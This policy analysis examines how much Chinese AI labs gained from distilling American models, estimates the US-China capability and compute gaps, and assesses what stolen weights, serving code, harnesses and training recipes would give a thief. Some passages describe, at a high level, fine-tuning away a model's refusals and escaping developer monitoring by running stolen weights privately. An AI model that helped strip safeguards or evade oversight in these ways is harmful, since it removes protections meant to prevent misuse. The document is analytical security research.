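Test scores of finished models aren't enough to determine how much of China's progress comes from copying. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This difference could arise because Chinese developers copied programming skills, which may be easier to extract, or because they spent limited money on the skills that customers pay for.

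### The case for a large effect

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a US official told Reuters Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In their September advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the security agencies say the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Neither the official nor the agencies have published a measurement to support these claims.

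The agencies also say that the best-known evidence of Chinese efficiency, DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly copied. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies give no cost estimate of their own. They are right that one training run costs much less than developing a model, but that would be true even if DeepSeek had copied nothing.

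CNAS makes a better argument from the companies' behavior. They are technically strong, well funded and in fierce competition, and they put serious effort into copying. CNAS says it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the effort were not worthwhile. But copying is also cheap. Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects that a company can pay for answers as it uses them, while a large cluster of chips requires a big upfront commitment. Getting access to a banned model is also far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of GPUs. The companies' persistence therefore suggests that copied answers are worth more than they cost, but their value could still be modest.

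Some Chinese researchers have themselves described a dependence on copying. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as writing that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites an interview in which Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers openly describing distillation. In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, AsiaOne reports. These accounts are good evidence that distillation is common and that some insiders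 worry about it, but they don't measure how much it improves the models.

A shortage of good training data could explain the dependence. According to CNAS, China's equivalent of American data suppliers such as Scale AI is underdeveloped. Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading AI laboratories in 2026, reports the same in his newsletter Interconnected. One team told him it had wasted time and money on Chinese data vendors because the quality was so poor.

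Chinese companies are also short of computing power. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese models still stay within months of the frontier, which needs an explanation.

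Epoch AI considers three explanations for China's progress. Chinese companies might invent better methods faster, although American companies can afford more experiments and higher salaries. They might reproduce American ideas, although American companies can also reproduce Chinese ones. Or they might train on a stronger model's answers, which most clearly favours the company with fewer chips, but Epoch AI doubts that a several-fold saving can make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

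### The case for a modest effect

Lambert agrees that copied answers help, especially when a company hasn't yet built its own training process for a skill. But he doubts they are "a crucial factor" in what Chinese companies achieve in post-training.

Lambert's main reason is reinforcement learning, where producing the student model's own attempts takes most of the computing power. A company can't buy those attempts from Anthropic, so it needs its own chips and training software. He judges from published research that Chinese companies have built excellent systems for this. He also says that fitting a foreign model's answers into an existing training process is a research problem, so successful copying takes good engineering.

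American developers also train on text that models wrote. Lambert's institute used millions of GPU hours on synthetic data for Olmo 3, an open-weight model. Leading American companies can generate such data with their own best models, and they also pay experts to write out solutions. Chinese developers want the same kind of data and often find an American model the cheapest source. Without access to American models, they would have to spend more or accept worse data for a while, but they would still know how to train a model.

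Xu expects that a complete cut-off would be "a temporary setback" for some laboratories. He thinks China could build a data industry fairly easily if its developers needed one, because that is much simpler than making advanced chipmaking machines. He also argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax need the shortcut most, because laboratories inside groups like Alibaba and Xiaomi can use data from the groups' other businesses.

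This last argument is weaker now than when Xu made it. Anthropic had not then publicly accused any of the big technology groups, but it has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi. Data from shoppers and phone users may be a poor substitute for a strong model's reasoning, or the big groups may have copied because it was cheap.

Chinese companies have also made advances of their own. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. Low prices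 and downloadable weights explain some of that, but the models must also be good enough to build on.

Lambert rejects Bessent's view that copying means China will stay behind. He recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus well. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model distilled from American models will surpass them.

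### How much text did the companies collect?

Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible when a model works through a long programming task.

For comparison, CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the entire supervised fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. The table's token estimates come from dividing Lambert's total by 16 million exchanges, which gives about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and multiplying that by each company's number of exchanges. The table also includes Anthropic's June figure for operators affiliated with Alibaba.

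| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |
| Alibaba (June) | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion | 42–113 times |

DeepSeek's share is smaller than the fine-tuning set for just one of its models. Epoch AI separately estimates the R1 data at about 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, and DeepSeek's share is smaller than that too. The share may be even lower than estimated, because DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to grade answers, and a grade can be very short. Lambert expected these exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He suspected that a small team had made the requests without much of the company knowing.

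CNAS overlooks this difference. It says the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. But an equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set, and the real split was far from equal.

MiniMax's share is large enough that it could have discarded most of Claude's answers and still had a full fine-tuning set. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. He says the amount of data MiniMax collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

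The low figure for DeepSeek covers only one campaign against one American company, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained from copying overall. At Lambert's rate, the 12.1 million rerouted exchanges that Anthropic alleged in September would contain 113 to 303 billion tokens. But an ordinary customer's question probably produces far less text than a long programming task.

The amount of text does not determine the benefit either. Hu and colleagues greatly improved a model with fewer than a thousand answers, while a company could collect billions of tokens of near-identical answers and gain little from most of them.

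### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that, by this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025, according to SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's chart. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Epoch AI reports that the best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 5-point gap represents roughly four months of progress.

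There is more than one fair way to turn points into months, however, because companies release models in steps. A blogger who writes as scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three. R1 shows how much the choice matters. It scored about 139 in January 2025:

- The best American model it had beaten was OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 137 and came out in September 2024. This puts R1 about four months behind.
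- The next American model above it was o1, which scored 143 and came out in December 2024. This puts R1 about one month behind.
- On a smooth trend of 14 points a year, R1 was about three months behind.

Other measures differ even more. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by only 2.7% in March. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that in early December the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon at 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

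Part of that difference comes from a change in the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions to its index. Under the previous version, the same Kimi model had ranked fourth. Lambert warned in February that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look a little closer to the frontier than they are. Harder, unpublished tests would reveal that, but they would also lower the score of a model that had copied a narrow set of skills.

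Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be up to nine months and lists the crackdown on distillation among the causes. Four to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for late 2026, and the higher end is more likely if the new Artificial Analysis scores are a good guide.

### Would the gap look different without copying?

A developer that trains its model on Claude's answers can't start until it has access to Claude. It must then collect and filter the answers, train the model and test the result. Copying would therefore tend to keep it some months behind.

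But a developer that never copied an answer could show the same lag. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months. Epoch AI also cites a small academic team that came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and from limited public information. Epoch AI suspects that the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly steady because the ratio of the two countries' computing power has too.

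The dates don't fit well with the claim that copying is the main reason China caught up. On Epoch AI's index, the gap narrowed mostly between September 2023 and January 2025, but the security agencies date the copying campaigns from late 2024. The gap then widened during 2025, even as the alleged campaigns spread to more companies. Still, earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown faster without the campaigns. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

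American companies' recent efforts to block copying might provide better evidence. If Chinese models depend heavily on answers from American models, their progress should slow as those answers become harder to get. 祁 thinks the blocking is one reason the gap may be widening again, but he also cites tighter limits on chips and American companies' growing use of AI to develop AI. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Because these changes are happening at the same time, a wider gap doesn't show how much each contributed.

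*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) suggests that it would be more revealing to ask what would happen if American companies slowed down. The paper separates China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States. The second group includes copied answers, smuggled chips, espionage and the everyday help Chinese engineers get from American models.

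If the best American model stopped improving, a company that depended on its answers would gradually run out of new things to learn from it, while a company with strong methods of its own would keep improving and might overtake the American model. American developers have not paused long enough to show which description better fits DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

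## What could a thief do with stolen weights alone?

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model at once. No public evidence confirms that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. The number of chips needed to run a stolen model is easier to estimate than the chance of a theft, because manufacturers publish their chips' memory and speed.

### What does the file provide?

A thief could run the model without the developer monitoring its use. When people use Claude or GPT through an account, the developer can examine their requests and close the account. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models, each with its own job, to attack real organisations. This became public because the attacker relied on Anthropic's models. If an attacker ran stolen weights on private machines, Anthropic would have no requests to examine.

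The thief would also escape many of the safeguards. Filters that check requests and answers are separate software, so they don't come with the weights. The model's tendency to refuse does come with them, but further training can weaken it, as Budathoki and colleagues found with small models. A thief could deliberately weaken it by training the model on examples of compliance, as hobbyists already do with open-weight models. The same kind of fine-tuning could make the model better at a chosen job, such as analysing Chinese military software.

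Finally, the thief could study how the developer built the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The file's structure shows how many layers the model has, how large they are and whether the model divides its work among specialised parts called experts. It shows much less about the training data, and nothing about failed experiments.

### What would still be missing?

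Stolen weights do not include the serving software, which spreads the model over many chips and handles many requests at once. Epoch AI finds that this software alone can change performance more than tenfold on identical chips. Chinese companies already serve large models of their own, so a thief there would have software to start from, but would have to adapt it to an unfamiliar model.

That would probably be harder on Huawei's Ascend chips, whose programming tools Epoch AI judges to be years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this failure is better evidence that fine-tuning a stolen model on Ascend chips would be difficult than that running it would be.

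The thief would also lack the model's harness. They could connect the model to a different harness, though the model might work less well with unfamiliar tools. The thief also wouldn't get the next version. The owner still has the training data, the training software and the people who know how to use them, and can keep improving the model.

### How many chips would one copy need?

Take an invented model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), each stored as one byte. The file is 1,000 gigabytes (GB), or one terabyte (TB). To run the model at a useful speed, the chips must hold the whole file in fast memory, with room for the text of each conversation. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

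- The model handles 100 conversations at once, and each needs 2 GB of working memory. The total is therefore 1,200 GB.
- The chips read all 1,200 GB once to add one token to every conversation.
- They reach half their advertised memory speed, and memory speed is what limits them.
- The table counts only the tokens that the model writes. Reading long prompts takes extra work.

Huawei's most suitable current chip is the Ascend 950DT. Huawei lists a version with 144 GB of memory, but Epoch AI assumes that those shipping in 2026 have 96 GB. One copy needs 1,200 GB, so it would take 13 of these chips. Each chip can read 4 TB per second, so 13 could read 52 TB per second in theory and 26 TB at half speed. At half speed, they could read the 1,200 GB about 22 times a second, which gives each of the 100 conversations about 22 tokens per second, or about 2,200 in total.

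| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Chips per copy | Tokens per second per copy | Copies on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 13 | 2,200 | 770 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 10 | 670 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 9 | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 5 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The 950PR does badly here because it uses slower memory. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which depends more on computing speed and less on memory speed, so a real installation might pair it with the 950DT.

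The results depend heavily on the assumptions, including the size of the model, which American developers keep secret for their leading models. If each parameter took two bytes, a copy would need 23 of the 950DTs instead of 13. If the thief's serving software were ten times worse, each conversation would get about two tokens per second, which is slower than most people read.

A smaller setup of one server with eight H200s would also work, since its 1,128 GB of memory can hold the file and 64 conversations. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October such a server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, or roughly $900,000. That was about three times the price a year earlier, but an intelligence service could easily afford it.

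Fine-tuning can take far more memory than running the model. A common rule of thumb for adjusting every weight is 16 bytes per parameter, because the training software also stores a more precise copy of the weights and a record of recent corrections. For the invented model, that is 16 TB, or the memory of 114 H200s. Another method needs much less memory because it keeps the stolen weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

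### How much computing power does China have?

Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak calculating speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By this measure, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million, including capacity it rents from Western cloud companies. A colleague of the analyst behind that count estimated how much computing Chinese AI work requires and got 2.8 million. The two did not share their numbers beforehand, but ChinaTalk concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

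Epoch AI's figures imply that China had a lower total of around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 of them, roughly a third, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million because much smuggling goes undetected. One clue is a mismatch in customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

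The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, and smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points. The five American companies would still have almost nine times as much as China, without counting other American owners. The Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites puts the American advantage closer to five to one.

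**Domestic chips.** The gap in new production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4%, using assumptions that favour Huawei. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate of 1–2% of American production. These figures leave out smaller Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon, which aimed to make half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

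Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. It estimates that Chinese-made HBM will supply only about 240,000 of that year's Ascend chips. Even this may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer had reached volume production by late November.

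Supply may improve soon. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could mass-produce HBM3E, a more advanced type, in 2027. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei has also moved its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. But a new processor doesn't help much without memory. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company had only Chinese HBM.

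Running a stolen model depends more on memory than on calculating speed, so comparisons of calculating speed understate how well Huawei could do it. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would have nearly 200 times the total calculating speed of Huawei's, but 71 times the total memory speed.

**Licensed Nvidia chips.** Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, enough for each to run about 1,100 copies of the invented model. American licences are understood to allow each company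 up to 100,000, but most must stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the total calculating speed of Huawei's 2026 output. China's computing power therefore depends partly on how long Beijing will accept a shortage to protect its own chipmakers.

Chinese companies are also ordering weaker Nvidia cards that American rules allow. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (Reuters, 2026) reports orders for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) says Nvidia may fill only 5–10% of them. According to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), the buyers mainly want the cards for inference, but commercial shipments won't begin until early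 2027.

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips in Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, though Chinese customers use only part of that market.

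Keeping stolen weights on rented machines would be risky. The data centre's owner might discover the weights, and the American government could press the owner to cut off access. A careful thief would keep the model on chips in China, even if faster ones were available in Malaysia.

### Which uses need few copies?

Finding software flaws takes very few chips. One copy of a stolen model running on 13 Ascend chips would generate about 190 million tokens a day, or roughly 140 million words. If a thorough search of one program took 10 million tokens, which is only a guess, that copy could search 19 programs a day. A hundred copies on 1,300 chips could search 1,900.

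A thief could also use the model for targeted research, for example in weapons design or chipmaking. A thousand copies could work on 100,000 problems at once. They would need 13,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, about 4% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. The thief would probably run short of laboratories and human experts to test the model's ideas before running short of chips.

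A simple public chat service would take more chips. If 500 million people each received 5,000 tokens a day, the thief would need about 13,000 copies of the model, running on about 170,000 chips, and perhaps two or three times as many to handle busy hours. China could do this, but only by taking chips from its own companies' services.

A thief would not have enough chips to run agents that work for hours on each task for a mass market. Running 100 million of these agents at once would take a million copies of the model and 13 million 950DT chips. If all of China's 2.7 million H100-equivalents were actual H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, they could run about 180,000 copies, leaving none for other AI work.

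A thief who wants to hide the theft also has a reason to prefer the smaller uses. If the thief offered the model to the public, its owner could detect the theft by sending it questions and comparing the answers with the original's. An intelligence agency could avoid this by running a few hundred copies privately.

### How quickly would a stolen model age?

China's best models trail the best American ones by roughly four to nine months. If that gap holds, a leading American model stolen on its release day would stay ahead of China's own models for about that long, and one stolen before its release would give the thief more time. Once Chinese models caught up, a company would have little reason to keep using a stolen one, especially if doing so could get it into trouble.

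The stolen model would also fall behind its owner's newer ones. If American models keep improving at their recent pace on Epoch AI's index, it would be about 7 points behind after six months, a wider gap than the one between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

Matching the stolen model also takes less computing power over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a rival could train an equally good language model with an eighth of the original computing power.

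What a spy service learned from the model could stay useful for longer than the model itself. Lohn points out that organisations often take a long time to install security fixes, because some systems are hard to restart and an update can crash them. A flaw found in the first week could still give the thief a way into a power company's network after the model was out of date. But the model's owner can search the same software for flaws, and the thief can't use one that the power company has already fixed.

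## How could stolen research make a stolen model more effective?

A stolen model becomes outdated as its owner builds better ones. A thief who also had the owner's research could run the model more cheaply, teach it new skills and perhaps build a successor. No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen both a model and the research behind it. In the closest confirmed case, Linwei Ding stole files that described Google's supercomputers but included no model weights. Researchers have measured how much AI systems improve with better methods, though, which gives a rough idea of how much each kind of research would help a thief.

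### Having a model and knowing how to build one

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stolen weights, which a thief can use immediately without further research, from stolen insights, which can't be run but which a developer can apply to one model after another and adapt to its own chips. They argue that some insights are worth more than any single model because they provide "the capacity to build frontier AI".

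Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without these could sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use it to fix one weakness. They don't estimate how much any theft would help, so the estimates below combine published measurements with assumptions about what a thief could do.

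Using stolen insights in a commercial product also carries less risk of exposure than using a stolen model. The model's answers could reveal the theft, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

### More answers from the same chips

Serving software determines how much work a chip does. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) followed the software for DeepSeek's V4 Pro model after its release in April 2026. On Nvidia's B200 chips, engineers changed only the software and raised output about 1.7 times in six weeks, from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second for each megawatt of power. On AMD's MI355X chips, output rose more than a hundredfold in a month, but most of that gain came from repairing software that barely worked, producing only one or two tokens per second for each user at the start.

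NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports a gain of 2.77 times in six months on another Nvidia system, the GB300, running DeepSeek's R1.

Take the invented model with one trillion parameters, which needs 13 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and writes about 2,200 tokens per second. If the Nvidia gains carried over, the same chips would write between 3,700 and 6,100. That estimate of 2,200 already assumed that the chips reach half their advertised memory speed, so reading the weights faster could at most double it. To gain more than that, the thief would have to get more out of each reading:

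- **Smaller weights.** If each parameter takes half a byte instead of one, the file shrinks from 1,000 GB to 500 GB. With working memory, one copy needs 700 GB and runs at about the same speed on eight chips instead of 13. The model may become less accurate, however, especially if its developer didn't train it for this.
- **Speculative decoding.** The large model checks several drafted tokens in one reading. If two out of three pass, that reading produces about three tokens instead of one, because the large model also adds a token of its own. Shan and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks when the chips are serving many requests at once.

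Both techniques are public. So are most of the improvements engineers made for V4, which went into vLLM and SGLang, two free serving programs. The thief would still have to adapt these programs to a secret architecture. V4 was an easier case, because anyone could download it and help with the thousands of hours of tuning. Even so, Nvidia's serving program corrupted V4 Pro's answers for more than a week. Nvidia's engineers had written part of the program for a smaller model, then removed the check that would have stopped that part from running on a larger one.

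A thief couldn't put a stolen model online and ask strangers to find such a fault. The owner's serving code would show how to run the model correctly, which would probably save weeks of work. That head start would be most of the code's value, since competent engineers could eventually tune the model themselves.

The code would also be written for the owner's chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of a smaller V4 model on 16 Huawei Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to the serving software and switch off several features that would have made it faster. Speculative decoding was unstable. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell as more were added. Some faults silently corrupted the model's answers without stopping the program.

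Yu tested only one system, with older chips than the 950DT. Shan and colleagues report that V4 ran well on the 950DT from the day of its release. But DeepSeek had designed V4 partly for Huawei's chips, which an American developer would not have done. Chinese engineers could use stolen serving code to understand a model's structure, but they would probably have to rewrite the parts that make it fast.

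### More finished tasks from the same answers

A harness gives a model its tools and instructions, so a better one might help the same model finish more work. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a leading harness. Nolan reports that developers might use the code to build open-source versions.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven harnesses, using a circulating snapshot of Claude Code's source. It found that Claude Code had 43 tools, some loaded only when needed, and a way for agents to start other agents. It also found that competitors were copying one another. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, had adopted Claude Code's exact vocabulary for "hooks", which let users attach their own commands to the program. Claude Code's users can see that vocabulary, so OpenAI wouldn't have needed the leaked source to copy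 it.

People don't need the source code to use Claude Code with a different model, either. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) connected the ordinary program to several Chinese models and compared it with two free harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of only about 100 lines and gives the model a single command-line tool. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, averaged where Liu and Han ran the test twice. It leaves out the 45 hardest tasks, which they tested separately.

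| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |

The Opus result is the closest to a thief's situation because it shows how Claude performs without Anthropic's harness. Opus completed only about 2% more tasks in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code had no advantage on the 45 hardest tasks, where Opus completed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, similarly found no sign that Claude Code or Codex beat METR's own simpler harnesses.

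Other comparisons show much larger differences. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for software engineering and 34% in a general-purpose one, while xAI's harness improved Grok 4's score by 14 to 16 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses and found that one Qwen model scored 24.3 points higher in the best than in the worst.

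Part of the explanation may be that many such comparisons run each combination only once. How a harness connects to the test also matters. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A badly chosen or badly connected harness can therefore make a good model perform badly, but a thief can avoid this by using a good free harness instead of stealing one.

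Harness design may matter more in larger projects. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on ProgramBench, which requires models to write whole programs. Together, the components raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.37 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.21. Well-defined file tools and helper agents designed for the task gave the most reliable gains. Stronger models benefited most from a complex harness when writing whole programs, while weaker models benefited most when fixing bugs.

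A stolen frontier model might therefore benefit from an elaborate harness, but not necessarily the one its developer built. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three tests, while the free OpenHands did better on the third. Codex was never the best harness for GPT.

The savings in computing power could matter more than the higher scores. In Liu and Han's tests, running the same tasks with the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than with the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. A thief who needed only a third of the computing power for each task could do three times as many tasks on the same chips.

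The Claude Code leak may have helped people who had no stolen weights. Roy Paz, a security researcher who reviewed the code for Fortune, said that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers work around the company's safeguards. Distillers could also study the code's routine for poisoning copied models and learn what to filter out.

### New skills for a stolen model

A post-training recipe specifies what a model should practise, how to grade its attempts and how to use the results. A thief who obtained the owner's latest recipe could apply it to older stolen weights and perhaps bring them closer to the owner's next release, without paying for pre-training.

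A good training recipe can greatly improve a model or reduce the computing time needed to train it. Alibaba's Qwen team got a better result from on-policy distillation than from reinforcement learning, using a tenth of the GPU hours. Hu, Lu and colleagues raised a model's mathematics score by more than 44 points with only 920 example answers. Both results come from published methods, and nobody has published a measurement of how much a stolen recipe improved a model.

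The gain from a stolen recipe would probably be smaller, because a finished frontier model already contains the results of its owner's post-training. Repeating the same recipe would add little, and further training can harm a model, as it did most of the models that Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase tested. A stolen recipe would help most if it were newer than the stolen model, or if the weights had been copied before post-training began.

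The recipe could also help the thief adapt the model to a different harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on work done in one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. Opus 5.5 didn't have this problem, so its developer may have trained it to work with many kinds of tools. But a thief might still have to train the model to use specialised Chinese software, which would be easier with the original recipe.

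Better serving software would also help with reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts takes the largest share of the computing. If the software made the model run 1.7 times as fast, the thief could generate 1.7 times as many attempts on the same chips in the same time.

### How much computing power is a lead in methods worth?

Pre-training methods wouldn't improve the stolen weights, but they could help the thief build a successor. Their value depends on how quickly methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year, which they round to three.

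Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If efficiency triples every year, a developer whose methods are *t* years ahead gets 3^*t* times as much effective compute from each chip, or three times as much with a one-year lead and nine times as much with a two-year lead.

To find the lead that would make up for a shortage of chips, set 3^*t* equal to the size of the shortage, *S*:

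t = ln S / ln 3

For a fivefold shortage, this is 1.61 / 1.10, or about 1.5 years. America's advantage in computing power is about five to one, according to the Federal Reserve analysis. The gap between individual companies can be more than tenfold, as it was between Anthropic and MiniMax in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Lead needed to offset a fivefold shortage | Lead needed to offset a tenfold shortage |
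|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 times (the estimate for 2012–2023) | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |

The rates of two and five are there only to show how much the answer depends on this assumption. The estimate of three covers progress only up to 2023, before the first reasoning models. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 suggests that methods may now be advancing faster, but METR measured what the models can do, not how much computing power they need.

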